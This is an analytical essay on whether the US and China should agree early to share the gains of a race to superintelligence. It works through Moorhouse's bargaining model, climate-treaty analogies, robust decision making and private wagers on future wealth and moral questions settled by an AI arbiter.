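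MacAskill and Moorhouse turned this into a bargain between the US and China, in which each would promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won the race to superintelligence. A country with a 20% chance of winning should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the leader should also prefer a guaranteed 80% of a very large total to an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing.

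Shares that match each country's odds of winning leave its average outcome unchanged and remove the risk, so a country that dislikes risk even slightly should accept them. When the odds are uneven, the favourite has less reason to accept an even split, because it would give up something on average. But shares that match the odds require the two governments to agree on the odds.

### Moorhouse's model

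In a 2026 paper, Moorhouse calculates what each side would accept. He assumes that without an agreement either the US or China is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage, that both know this, and that both assign the same probability, p, to the US winning. As in his simpler example, the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. An agreement can divide 10,000 units in any way, and he assumes both sides will keep it.

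Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. One unit has a utility of 0, 10 units have a utility of 1, 100 units have a utility of 2, and 10,000 units have a utility of 4. Without an agreement, the expected utility of the US is

p × 4 + (1 − p) × 0 = 4p

and China's is 4(1 − p). The certainty equivalent of the US, meaning the guaranteed amount that it values exactly as much as the gamble, is the number of units whose logarithm is 4p. That is 10^(4p), and China's is 10^(4(1 − p)). Both countries prefer any division that gives each of them more than its certainty equivalent. The surplus is what remains of the total after each has received exactly that much:

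S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At even odds, each country would prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble, so both would accept any split that gives each of them more than 1%. The surplus of 9,800 units measures how much the two countries together would be willing to give up for the agreement, not new resources that the agreement creates. Moorhouse points out that they could use some of the surplus for things that both value.

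Some agreement is better for both sides as long as neither is certain to win, but its terms become more lopsided as one side's victory becomes more likely. If the US has a 99% chance of winning, it will insist on at least 91% of the total. Still, both sides will accept an even split over a wide range of odds. The US accepts 5,000 units as long as 4p is no more than log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.70, so p can be as high as about 0.92. By the same calculation, China accepts an even split as long as p is at least about 0.08.

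### Why the expected surplus shrinks

The surplus is largest at even odds, so if the two countries start there, any news about who is winning will reduce it. If the US already has, say, an 80% chance of winning, it is less clear that they should hurry, because the race might become closer again and the surplus would then grow.

Moorhouse shows that the surplus should still be expected to shrink. His argument uses two facts. One is that p has no predictable drift. If both governments expected the US's chance to be higher next year, they would already have raised their estimate today. In symbols,

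E[pₜ₊₁ | pₜ] = pₜ

which makes p what mathematicians call a martingale. The other fact is that the surplus is a concave function of p, meaning that its graph bends downwards everywhere:

S″(p) = −16 (ln 10)² [10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))] < 0

On a curve like this, a step away from even odds costs more than a step of the same size towards them gains. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, then gives

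E[S(pₜ₊₁) | pₜ] ≤ S(pₜ)

Suppose, using numbers that are not Moorhouse's, that p is 0.8 today and is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9 next year. Today's surplus is 8,409. It would rise to 9,353 if the race became closer and fall to 6,016 if the US pulled further ahead. The average is 7,685, so the two countries should expect to lose 724 units of surplus by waiting a year.

### Who would hold out

Moorhouse argues that if the two countries will always split the surplus evenly, the leader has a reason to hold out and the country that is behind should want to sign, even though its luck could change if it waited.

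In the same example, if the two countries sign today, each receives its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus, or 5,789 units for the US and 4,211 for China. If they wait a year, the US will get either 5,308 or 6,989, which it values as much as a guaranteed 6,091, more than it gets by signing today. China will get either 4,692 or 3,011, which it values as much as a guaranteed 3,759, less than it gets by signing today.

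China can persuade the US not to wait by giving up another 375 units today. The US then gets 6,164 and China keeps 3,836, which both prefer to what they expect from delay. Moorhouse appeals to the Coase theorem, the idea that people who can bargain freely will find the arrangement that leaves the most to share. Real governments may find this harder, because the weaker country would have to publicly concede more than half the surplus to a rival based on a forecast.

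The example also suggests that a short delay does less harm than the fall in the surplus implies. The two countries' valuations of waiting, 6,091 and 3,759, add up to about 9,850, so they lose the equivalent of about 150 units by waiting, not 724. The rest of the fall comes from averaging certainty equivalents as if the countries were indifferent to risk. The least that the US would accept will be either 631 or 3,981 next year. The average of those is 2,306, well above today's 1,585. But a country with logarithmic utility that doesn't know which of the two it will get values the prospect at exactly 1,585, so its fallback has not really improved.

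On this measure, most of the loss from delay comes late in the race. If the two countries start from even odds and split the surplus evenly whenever they sign, they lose the equivalent of about 830 units by waiting until one of them has a 90% chance of winning, about 5,900 by waiting until one has a 99% chance, and all 9,800 by waiting until the result is certain. Moorhouse's conclusion that the countries lose by waiting still holds, but the model supports signing before the race is nearly decided much more strongly than it supports signing this year. A government that relied on this would need to know how close the race was to being decided, and during an intelligence explosion the odds might go from even to 99% in a few weeks.

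### Changing the assumptions

The size of the surplus depends heavily on the inputs, above all on how much the countries dislike risk. The figures below are again new, not Moorhouse's.

If the two countries are indifferent to risk, the surplus disappears, because at even odds each values the gamble at 5,000.5 units and there are only 10,000 to divide. If they value r units at √r, as the farmers do, the surplus at even odds is about 4,900, half of Moorhouse's figure. Both then prefer an even split to the gamble only if p is between about 0.30 and 0.70.

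Logarithmic utility implies a very strong dislike of risk over this range. A government would prefer a guaranteed share of slightly more than 1% of the future's resources to a coin toss for all of them. It would consider a fall from 10 units to 1 exactly as bad as missing a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. These preferences are reasonable for a government that mainly wants its people to be safe and prosperous. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of its output would provide everyone with $40,000 a year, and beyond some such point more resources would add little to ordinary comfort.

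Other goals take more resources to satisfy. *Superintelligence 28* mentions that returns to resources may diminish less in future, for example if resources can buy people longer lives instead of more entertainment than they have time for. A leader who wants to spread an ideology to as many star systems as possible might value the thousandth as highly as the first. Such a leader would see little point in insurance against losing, but is also the rival the other side would most want an agreement with.

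The surplus also depends on how much the loser keeps. If it kept 100 units instead of 1, each side's certainty equivalent at even odds would be 1,000 and the surplus 8,000. If the winner took 9,000 and the loser kept 1,000, the surplus would be 4,000. There may also be no winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage may be lower than it seems, even if it develops AGI first. Suppose the race has a 90% chance of ending in a stand-off with 5,000 units each, and each side has a 5% chance of winning and leaving the other with 1 unit. The surplus is then about 3,200. Insurance against domination is still worth having at those odds, but it is worth about a third as much as when one side was certain to win and the loser kept 1 unit.

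The assumption that both sides agree on p is perhaps the least realistic. If each government thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, their estimates add up to 140%, so at least one is wrong. In Moorhouse's model, both would still accept an even split, because each values its supposed 70% chance at only 631 units. The split fails only when each puts its own chance above about 92%. With the farmers' milder dislike of risk, however, that threshold falls to about 70%, which is not an unusual level of confidence for a government in a race.

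Hirshleifer pointed out that people who confidently disagree about an outcome may pay to learn it even when the information is worth less to society than it costs. Suppose that a horse race costs $100 to run and that knowing the fastest horse is worth $5 to society. The race is a waste, but if several owners are each convinced that their own horse will win and expect to make $90 from betting on it, they will gladly share the cost. If they instead had the same beliefs and disliked risk, they would pay to keep the result unknown until they had insured one another.

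### What sharing does to the race itself

Moorhouse's model treats the race as a lottery and assumes that an agreement wouldn't change the odds or the prizes. But a government that expects to receive half of everything whether it wins or loses has less reason to hurry, so an agreement could also make the race less dangerous.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which a catastrophe would harm every competitor equally. The shared danger doesn't slow the race, because each competitor suffers the same loss whether it or a rival deploys the system, so the loss cancels out when it compares the two. Competitors may then deploy AGI even when the expected value of doing so is negative. The paper calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", and finds that greater danger makes the region larger. Sharing the prize works better, because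 it reduces what a competitor gains by being first. If the prize is shared enough, the region disappears.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when a mutual pause on superintelligence would be stable, points the same way. When winning brings a smaller advantage, both countries need less fear of losing control of AI to prefer a pause. The model also supports acting before too much is known. States tend to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible and not very worried about catastrophe, while moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions. But this uncertainty is about whether anyone can win, not about who will. A government that is unsure whether superintelligence can be built may pause more readily, but it may also see less need for a treaty on dividing the gains.

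The models do not show whether anyone would trust a sharing agreement signed today enough to change their behaviour. A government that expects its rival to break the agreement will keep racing, and the agreement will give it neither insurance nor safety.

### Is it better for everyone else if two powers survive?

An agreement that suits Washington and Beijing might still be bad for other people, but Moorhouse thinks outsiders should generally welcome it. A single autocrat could impose parochial values on the whole world, and nobody could leave. Even two different systems would let people compare them, and competition might improve both.

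He also argues from moral uncertainty that someone who doesn't know which values are right should be reluctant to stake the entire future on one set. But splitting the future is not enough by itself to make this argument work. Suppose an observer thinks American and Chinese values are equally likely to be right, and that the future is as good as the share of resources devoted to the right ones. Tossing a coin for everything gives an even chance of a perfect future, and an even split guarantees one that is half as good, so the two options are equally good on average.

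The advantage comes from moral trade, in which groups with different values each concede what matters less to them in return for what matters more. One power might care most about preventing animal suffering, and the other about settling as many worlds as possible. If the second agreed to ban factory farms on its worlds in exchange for some of the first's territory, each could achieve more of what it valued than it could alone with half the resources. If such trade let each power achieve 70% of what it could have with all the resources, the observer should prefer the split to a sole ruler, who would have nobody to trade with. Moorhouse thinks these benefits would exist even if the two powers were going to avoid war anyway.

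Two lasting powers might also fight. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that in a period of explosive growth, countries that skimp on safety or ignore the interests of digital minds may grow faster, which puts pressure on more scrupulous countries to copy them. They also warn that new weapons could make blackmail easier and would favour the callous, since a government that values its people's lives can't credibly threaten to destroy them. Competition may also push societies to hand over more and more decisions to AI, even if their people end up worse off.

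Bostrom and colleagues give another reason to worry about divided power. AI might lead someone to discover a cheap doomsday device, and preventing anyone from building it could require more surveillance and restraint than rival governments would ever agree to. They think it might therefore be better for some actor to have a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if disaster were otherwise likely. An agreement that ensures nobody can dominate would remove that last resort.

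A rough calculation, again not Moorhouse's, shows how differently the two powers and an outsider might judge this danger. Suppose that sharing power brings some chance of a war that leaves each side with 1 unit. With logarithmic utility and even odds in the race, both governments would prefer to share if the chance of war was below about 46%. An outsider who cares only about the total, and thinks that moral trade would make a peaceful shared world 10% better than a world with one ruler, should prefer sharing only if the chance of war is below about 9%. If the war might kill everyone, logarithmic utility is unusable, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even a tiny chance of extinction would outweigh every other consideration.

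The outsider also has to ask how likely war is without an agreement, since a country that is falling behind has reason to attack while it still can. An agreement that prevented that war might lower the total risk even though it left two armed powers in place, but nobody has good estimates of either risk.

Most people live in neither country, and a treaty that gave each half of everything would leave them with whatever the two chose to give away. Bostrom and colleagues think this would be unfair even if everyone survived, because a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI shares the risk that superintelligence will destroy humanity and so should share the benefits too. By Moorhouse's figures, if the two powers had even odds of winning, both would still prefer an agreement that set aside 90% of the resources for the rest of the world over a race for everything.

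The dangers of war and of a doomsday device call for terms that cover more than ownership. Bostrom and colleagues ask that someone be able to stabilise the world in an emergency, but this need not be a conqueror. Two governments could keep separate territories and values and still set up a joint authority over the few technologies that could destroy them both. This would preserve most of the variety that Moorhouse hopes for, but it is a more demanding agreement than a division of resources, and the governments would have to reach it while they were still rivals.

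## Weighing what is learned by waiting against what is lost

People who want to wait point to what the US and China could learn in the meantime, while Moorhouse's model measures what the two countries would lose by waiting. The calculation below combines both. It is new, but its numbers come from Moorhouse's Forethought paper.

Suppose the odds are even today, so that an even split gives each country 5,000 units. If the countries wait, suppose they negotiate once one of them has a 90% chance of winning, and that each is equally likely to be that one. By the earlier figures, the leader will then insist on 3,981 units and the other country on 2.5, leaving a surplus of 6,016. With logarithmic utility, an even chance of two amounts is worth the square root of their product, so the value of waiting today depends on how the bargaining goes:

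- If they share the surplus equally, the leader gets about 6,989 units and the other country 3,011. Today that prospect is worth about 4,587 to each.
- If the leader takes the whole surplus, the other country gets 2.5 units, and waiting is worth about 158.
- If they reach no deal, the race continues and waiting is worth 100.

Signing now has a different drawback, because people who write terms in ignorance may reserve land for uses nobody turns out to want, or ban a technology that both countries later need. If rigid early terms waste a share w of what they divide, and later terms would waste nothing, the early deal is worth 5,000 × (1 − w) to each country. If the later bargain would be equal, signing now is better than waiting only when w is below about 8%. That threshold rises to about 97% if the leader would take the whole surplus later, and to 98% if there would be no later deal.

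These answers are very far apart. Any two governments drafting a permanent treaty about unfamiliar technology should expect to waste more than 8% of its value, so a limit of 8% would rule out signing. But if the leader will take everything later, they should sign even if they expect the treaty to waste nine tenths of what it divides. The shrinking surplus can't determine whether they should sign, because it falls from 9,800 to 6,016 however the later bargaining goes.

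### How the later bargaining might go

Moorhouse expects that once the parties know their relative positions, the terms will depend more on bargaining power than on the general welfare. That suggests harsh terms for the weaker side, though a country with a 10% chance of winning still has some leverage, because the leader can't remove its own 10% chance of losing nearly everything without that country's agreement. How much the weaker country can get in return depends on which side can hold out longer and whether the leader can convince it that an offer is final.

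The length of the wait matters too. The table shows how much waiting is worth to each country today, with the largest tolerable waste in brackets.

| Odds when they negotiate | Equal shares of the surplus | Leader takes the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 4,991 (0.2%) | 398 (92%) |
| 90 to 10 | 4,587 (8%) | 158 (97%) |
| 99 to 1 | 2,052 (59%) | 105 (98%) |

Two countries that trust each other to share the surplus equally lose almost nothing by waiting until the odds are 70 to 30, so even a little learning would justify the delay. But they need to be very sure of that trust. A 10% chance that the leader will take the whole surplus once the odds reach 90 to 10 raises the tolerable waste from 8% to 34%.

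Uncertainty about how much an early treaty would waste favours waiting. Suppose the treaty will probably work perfectly but might be ruinous, leaving each country with 1 unit. If the later bargain would be equal, a chance of ruin just over 1% is enough to make waiting better. If the leader would take the whole surplus in the later bargain, signing early is better unless the chance of ruin exceeds about 40%.

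The range also depends on Moorhouse's assumption about risk. If governments dislike risk only as mildly as the two farmers do, the tolerable waste at 90 to 10 runs only from 20% with equal sharing to 39% if the leader takes the surplus. The later bargaining then matters less, and the quality of the early terms matters more.

Later terms may also be wasteful, because better information does not guarantee better judgement. If they would waste a fifth of what they divide, the tolerable waste in early terms with equal sharing rises from 8% to 27%. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much worse the early terms are than those the same governments, or their successors, would actually write later.

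### Climate treaties before and after learning

Economists have studied a similar choice in climate policy, where governments can sign a treaty now or wait until they know how much damage warming will do and to whom. Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, describe two opposing views of how uncertainty affects negotiations. Oran Young argued that uncertainty makes agreement easier, because negotiators' positions harden once each country knows whether it will win or lose. Richard Cooper thought countries would agree only after most of the uncertainty was gone.

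The first model to address the question supports Young. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, consider three countries that decide whether to join a treaty and then how much to cut their emissions. Everyone knows the total benefit of cutting emissions, but not how the three countries will share it. All three join if they negotiate before finding out, but at most two join if they negotiate afterwards. Na and Shin conclude that better scientific information may harm society, because countries form coalitions more readily when they are alike, and they are more alike before they learn their shares.

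An example with three countries shows how this happens. Its payoffs follow a later version of the model, but the arithmetic is new. Each unit of emissions cut by any country is worth 1 to the first country, 2 to the second and 3 to the third. Cutting q units costs a country ½q². Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group.

Before learning, each country expects a benefit of 2 for every unit cut by any country. If all three join, each cuts 6 units and expects a net benefit of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. If one stayed out, it would cut 2 units while the others cut 4 each, and its expected net benefit would be 2 × 10 − 2 = 18. It gains nothing by staying out, so the treaty just holds.

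After learning, the country with the smallest benefit would get 18 − 18 = 0 as a member and 10.5 outside, so it leaves. The other two cannot sustain a treaty either, because the country with the middle benefit would get 9.5 from a treaty between them and 10 without one. The three countries end up with a combined 29, when they could have had 54 by signing before learning.

A side payment can restore the agreement. If the country that benefits most pays 12 to the one that benefits least, each of them does better inside than outside, the third loses nothing by staying, and the total is 54 again. Finus and Pintassilgo (2009) show in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning* that this holds more widely. In their model, learning does harm only in exceptional cases. With many countries and suitable payments, learning who benefits most can even produce a larger treaty, because the differences between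 countries increase what they gain from working together.

Their model also qualifies Na and Shin's favorable result. With more than three countries, only three join even when they negotiate in ignorance, and the rest benefit without joining. In *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Fujita also extends Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and finds that it makes little difference whether they negotiate before or after learning.

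#### When nobody knows the size of the danger

Kolstad and Ulph study a different kind of ignorance, in which all countries will suffer equally from warming but none knows how badly. In their model, each country chooses whether to pollute. Polluting gives it 1 unit of benefit but harms every country by the same unknown amount.

Suppose there are ten countries and the cost is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. At 0.2, a treaty needs five members before stopping pollution is worthwhile for them as a group. A sixth would be free to leave, since the other five would carry on without it. At 0.5, two members are enough, so only two join, and the treaty is smaller even though the danger is worse.

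If the countries learn the cost before deciding whether to join, the world falls short of full cooperation by 5 units when the cost is low and by 32 when it is high, or 18.5 on average. If they decide without knowing it, they act on the average cost of 0.35, three join, and the expected shortfall is 17.5. Learning first therefore attracts more members on average but leaves the world slightly worse off. Joining first and learning the cost before choosing whether to pollute is worse still, with an expected shortfall of 21, because only two countries join, and if the cost is low, those two also pollute.

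That last result, which counts against joining a treaty now and settling its obligations later, depends on the all-or-nothing choice, under which better information can't help a country cut emissions by the right amount. In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, countries choose how much to cut. When the only unknown is the total benefit, three countries join whether they learn it early or late, and learning it before they choose their cuts makes the world better off.

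Learning about costs can help for a similar reason. In Finus and Pintassilgo's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, countries that know who can cut emissions cheaply can assign more of the cuts to them. This knowledge always improves the result if countries can make side payments. If they can't, learning before deciding whether to join reduces membership, and the benefits of learning outweigh that loss only when there are at least eight countries.

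Kolstad and Ulph (2011), in *Uncertainty, Learning and Heterogeneity in International Environmental Agreements*, extended their model to countries with independent risks. According to Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, the two Kolstad and Ulph papers, which assumed that countries are indifferent to risk, found that ignorance gave the best result for a significant majority of the values they tried. Ulph and colleagues find that learning before joining is usually better when countries strongly dislike risk and all face the same danger.

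Moorhouse's model seems to imply the opposite, because its whole reason for signing early is a strong dislike of risk. The two cases differ in who bears the risk. If warming is severe for everyone, no country can compensate the others, but in a race for dominance one side's loss is the other's gain, so each can insure the other.

#### What carries over to AGI

The climate models support the conclusion drawn earlier from the Hirshleifer effect that the US and China have more reason to sign an agreement before learning who will win than before learning how dangerous the technology is.

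However, the side payments that save late climate treaties may not be available after a race to AGI. They work because every country can still contribute something once the uncertainty is resolved, even if only a cut in its own emissions. A country that has lost the race may have nothing the winner needs. A bargain over safety is more like a climate treaty, because an unsafe system in one country may harm the other too, and the country that is behind can still offer to build its own systems carefully.

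In *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*, Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014) consider a danger whose likelihood depends on what countries do, as the likelihood of an AI accident does. They find that this kind of uncertainty may increase participation in agreements and can sometimes sustain full cooperation.

Not knowing who will win can also prevent agreement. Finus and Pintassilgo cite work by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik on trade reforms that benefit a country as a whole. When people can't tell beforehand who will gain and who will lose, they may favor the status quo, even if nobody dislikes risk. Legislators in Washington or Beijing asked to approve a treaty might react the same way. A division that looks like good insurance for the country could still threaten industries or officials who don't know how they would fare under it.

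### Waiting while rivals race

A race weakens the case for keeping options open, because whoever waits may lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses a model to show how large a share the loser must receive to make waiting worthwhile again.

A country that deploys AGI first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the other country receives a share S. Otherwise both countries suffer a loss D. Going first is therefore worth

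(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and letting the rival go first is worth

SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term cancels, so a country prefers to go first once V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π].

Suppose that building the system costs 1 (I), a disaster would do 100 in damage to each country (D), and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. If the loser gets nothing, each country wants to deploy first if the prize exceeds 1.1, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 12.2. Between those values is the "suicide region", where both countries race even though each expects to end up worse off. Guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize raises the first threshold to 5.6, but it also raises the second to 20.4 because the winner keeps less. The gap closes only when the loser's share reaches about 48%. The more dangerous the technology is relative to the cost of building it, the closer the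 required share gets to half.

A token payment to the loser would therefore do little to slow the race, but a nearly even split could let both countries wait until they knew whether their systems were safe. Agreeing early on shares might then give them time to learn about everything else. The model does not include the value of that time, since it only compares payoffs at the moment of deployment. It also assumes that both countries believe the loser will be paid.

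Monitoring can make the race to AGI safer or more dangerous. If inspectors show that a rival is years away from AGI, the leader has time to test its system properly. But a country that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose. The paper therefore recommends combining inspection with a shared prize.

The danger of the race also changes the earlier comparison between signing and waiting. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a catastrophe will leave each country with 1 unit while the two governments wait, and that an early agreement would prevent it. Even if they would later share the surplus equally, waiting is worth only about 3,009 units to each, and the waste they could tolerate in the early terms rises from 8% to 40%. This increase would not apply to an agreement that covered only ownership and did nothing to slow the race, because it would not prevent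 the catastrophe.

### Choosing without probabilities

Someone who thinks the two governments face deep uncertainty will object to all of these calculations, which require odds for the race, a list of the ways it could end and an estimate of how much drafting a treaty in ignorance would waste. The waste is the hardest to estimate, because anyone who could say what an early treaty would get wrong could correct it.

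The governments may also disagree about how the world works. The US and Chinese governments, for example, might not even agree on whether superintelligence is possible. Finus and Pintassilgo mention Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett's finding that governments that coordinate economic policy using different models of the economy can end up worse off than if each had acted alone. The climate treaty models avoid this problem by assuming that every country has the same expectations.

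Robust decision making is a method for choosing under such conditions. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it for long-range problems such as planning water supplies. They test each plan against many possible futures without first agreeing on a forecast, record how far it falls short of the best plan in each future, and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them. Then they identify the conditions in which that plan fails and try to repair it.

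A small version of the method compares three options: signing rigid terms now, signing terms that fix the shares but let the parties revise the rest, and waiting. All the figures are illustrative. Rigid terms waste either 5% or 80% of what they divide. Revising the terms avoids that waste but uses up 10%. If later bargaining is fair, the revisable treaty keeps its even split, while countries that waited share the surplus equally, which leaves the overall split at 90–10. If bargaining is harsh, the leader uses the revisions to push the treaty's split to 90–10, or takes the whole surplus if the countries waited. The table gives the value of each option to each country today.

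| Possible future | Rigid terms now | Revisable terms now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little waste, fair bargaining | 4,750 | 4,500 | 4,587 |
| Little waste, harsh bargaining | 4,750 | 2,700 | 158 |
| Much waste, fair bargaining | 1,000 | 4,500 | 4,587 |
| Much waste, harsh bargaining | 1,000 | 2,700 | 158 |

The revisable treaty is the best option in only one of the four futures, but at worst it achieves 57% of what the best option would have, compared with 22% for the rigid treaty and 3% for waiting. Ranking the options by their worst results doesn't require estimating how likely each future is.

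The table also shows that the disagreement is over how likely harsh bargaining and bad drafting are. If bargaining is sure to be fair, waiting is never more than 4% worse than the best option, so there is little reason to sign anything. If the drafting is sure to be good, the rigid treaty is best. The revisable treaty is attractive to people who think both harsh bargaining and bad drafting are possible.

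The weak point in the case for a revisable treaty is the assumption that a strong leader can push the split no further than 90–10. If the leader could use revision to take the whole surplus, the treaty would be worth about 143, slightly less than waiting. To prevent this, the parties would have to make the shares much harder to change than the other terms, and a leader would have a strong incentive to look for a way around that restriction.

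Robust decision making doesn't require probabilities, but people still have to think of the futures to test. None of the four futures above includes a discovery that makes an even split a disaster, such as a cheap weapon that only a single authority could control. Adding that future would make both early treaties look worse, and adding a war between a leader and a desperate rival would make waiting look worse. An analyst can search widely for such cases and ask opponents of each plan for more, but can't test a plan against a future nobody has imagined.

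## Private deals over future wealth and moral questions

Individuals can make early deals too, and unlike the US and China, they can ask a court to enforce them. Moorhouse's Forethought paper describes two kinds of deal that, like insurance, work only while the outcome is unknown. One depends on uncertainty about how much wealth there will be, and the other on uncertainty about which moral views are correct.

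### Insuring against a small total

Suppose future resources are equally likely to total 200 units or 20, and Annie and Bob will each own half either way. Annie is indifferent to risk, so she values her prospects at their average, 55 units. Bob has logarithmic preferences, like the two governments in Moorhouse's other model, so he values his the same as a guaranteed payment of about 31.6 units. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if the total is large, and that she will pay him 8 if it is small.

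Annie now ends up with either 130 units or 2, an average of 66. Bob ends up with 70 or 18, which he values as much as a guaranteed 35.5. His average holding falls from 55 to 44, but he prefers the deal because it protects him when he would be poorest. They have plenty of room to bargain, since Bob would pay up to about 44 units for the same protection and Annie would provide it for anything above 8.

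Unlike the US and China, Annie and Bob become rich or poor together, so they would have nothing to trade if they felt the same way about risk.

Two people with the same attitude to risk can still trade if they have different uses for wealth. Moorhouse imagines that Clara cares more than David about owning resources in a world where they can relieve a lot of wild animals' suffering. The two could agree that David pays Clara in that world and she pays him otherwise. Some philanthropists already do something similar on their own. For example, someone who wants to influence how AI develops can buy call options on AI companies, which pay most when the companies' shares rise sharply. That is probably when AI is advancing fastest and, in the buyer's view, when donations matter most.

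### Buying influence in case a moral view is right

Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that totalism is correct. This is the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing in total. If it is correct, she thinks each unit of resources can do 100 times as much good. She and Ben will each own 50 units whatever the answer, so the good she expects to do is

0.1 × 100 × 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 545

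Ben has no strong moral views and cares only about how many units he has. He sells Ava all 50 of the units he would own if totalism is correct, in return for 6 of the units she would own if it isn't. At odds of nine to one against totalism, a fair price would be about 5.6, so his expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4. Ava will have 100 units if totalism is correct and 44 if it isn't, and the good she expects to do rises to about 1,040.

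She can't do much better than double her impact with Ben, because he has nothing more to sell in the case she cares about. In a large market of people like Ben, she could stake everything. Each unit she gave up in the likelier case would buy nine in the other, leaving her with 500 units if totalism is correct and none if it isn't. She would then expect to do 5,000 units of good, about 9.2 times as much as without trading. If the view has a probability q and multiplies the value of resources by m, trading at fair odds multiplies her expected impact by

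m / (qm + 1 − q)

As m grows, this approaches 1/q, which is 10 in Ava's case. Even if resources did a million times as much good under totalism, she could not exceed tenfold. Higher stakes make the units she buys more valuable, but also the 50 she already had. Trading only lets her move wealth into the unlikely case, and fair odds limit how much she can move. A view with a 1% chance of being correct allows leverage of up to 100, and one with an even chance allows only 2.

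Other people who share Ava's values benefit from her trade without giving anything up, so their combined gain may be much larger than hers. Moorhouse suggests they could each agree to shift a little, but large groups are harder to organise, and any member can hold out for better terms.

He also argues that if some moral view is correct, these deals will move resources towards people who want to act on it. But the example assumes that Ben will keep counting units after he learns that totalism is correct. If the discovery changes what he cares about, he will have sold everything he owned in the one case where he had an important use for it.

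### What an AI arbiter would have to get right

Ava and Ben need a way to decide who has won. A wise mutual friend might do. Otherwise, Moorhouse suggests that they could appoint an AI model, perhaps one that doesn't exist yet, from a developer they both roughly trust. They would agree in advance on the question's wording, the date to ask it, and tests of the model's fairness, openness and rigour. On that date the model would review what people had learned, reason about the question itself, and either name a winner or cancel the deal.

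An AI isn't friends with either party, its biases may be easier to audit than a person's, and it could build a reputation by answering many similar questions fairly. Moorhouse also thinks an intelligence explosion might settle old moral questions within a few years, soon enough for people to want to bet on them.

But both parties to such a bet must expect good models to agree. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter doubts that they will, because there may be no single correct ethics to find. If one developer's model favours totalism and another's rejects it, the choice of model decides the bet. The bet's wording can also decide the outcome, since a model might call totalism "roughly correct" but deny that it should guide every decision. When a fortune depends on the answer, both sides also have a motive to influence how the developer trains the model.

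The arbiter's errors also reduce what Ava can gain. Suppose, with numbers that are not Moorhouse's, that the arbiter is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true. It will endorse totalism 26% of the time, and more than two thirds of those verdicts will be wrong because totalism was already unlikely. Even in a large market, Ava's leverage then falls from about 9.2 to 2.9. Letting the arbiter cancel doubtful cases would help, but a moral wager is of little use without a very reliable arbiter, especially when it concerns an unlikely view.

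### Bad luck and bad judgement

If the total turns out to be large, Bob will pay 30 units for insurance he didn't need, which is only bad luck. It would be more serious if he had misjudged his own dislike of risk. If he were really only as risk-averse as Moorhouse's two farmers, the deal would lower his certainty equivalent from about 43 units to 40, and it would have been a mistake even if the total turned out to be small and Annie paid him.

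In 2017, when the baseball player Fernando Tatis Jr. was a teenager in the minor leagues, a firm called Big League Advance paid him $2 million for 10% of his future major-league earnings, according to Front Office Sports' *Padres Star Fernando Tatis on Hook for Millions After Legal Setback* (2026). Four years later he signed a $340 million contract, and the firm's share of that contract alone is $34 million.

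Tatis would have owed nothing if he had never reached the major leagues, so whether the deal was bad depends on his chances when he signed. Ignoring interest and his other earnings, $2 million was a fair price if he had about a 6% chance of such a contract, and far too low if he had a 30% chance. We can't tell which from the fact that he succeeded. In his lawsuit, Tatis objected to the firm's conduct at the signing, accusing it of preying on "young, financially unsophisticated athletes" and misleading him (Times of San Diego, 2026).

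Moorhouse compares people who sign away future resources too early to children, who aren't allowed to take on debt. Tatis kept 90% of his earnings and can go on playing. But if AI does nearly all the work people are now paid to do, someone who has sold a claim to the wealth it creates may have no way to earn it back.

### Russia's vouchers

Moorhouse cites Russia's privatisation in the 1990s as a warning. The government distributed vouchers for shares in state companies equally to all citizens. He writes that most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

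The vouchers were cheap. About 144 million people received one, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*, and had until July 1994 to use it. Time magazine reported that vouchers with a face value of about $12 were selling for $6 or $7, and that as little as $840 million could buy all of them, enough for nearly half of Russia's industry. But The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization* reported that 30% of Russians sold theirs for cash, and estimated that 46% invested them. Tens of millions of people therefore sold their vouchers, but most probably did not.

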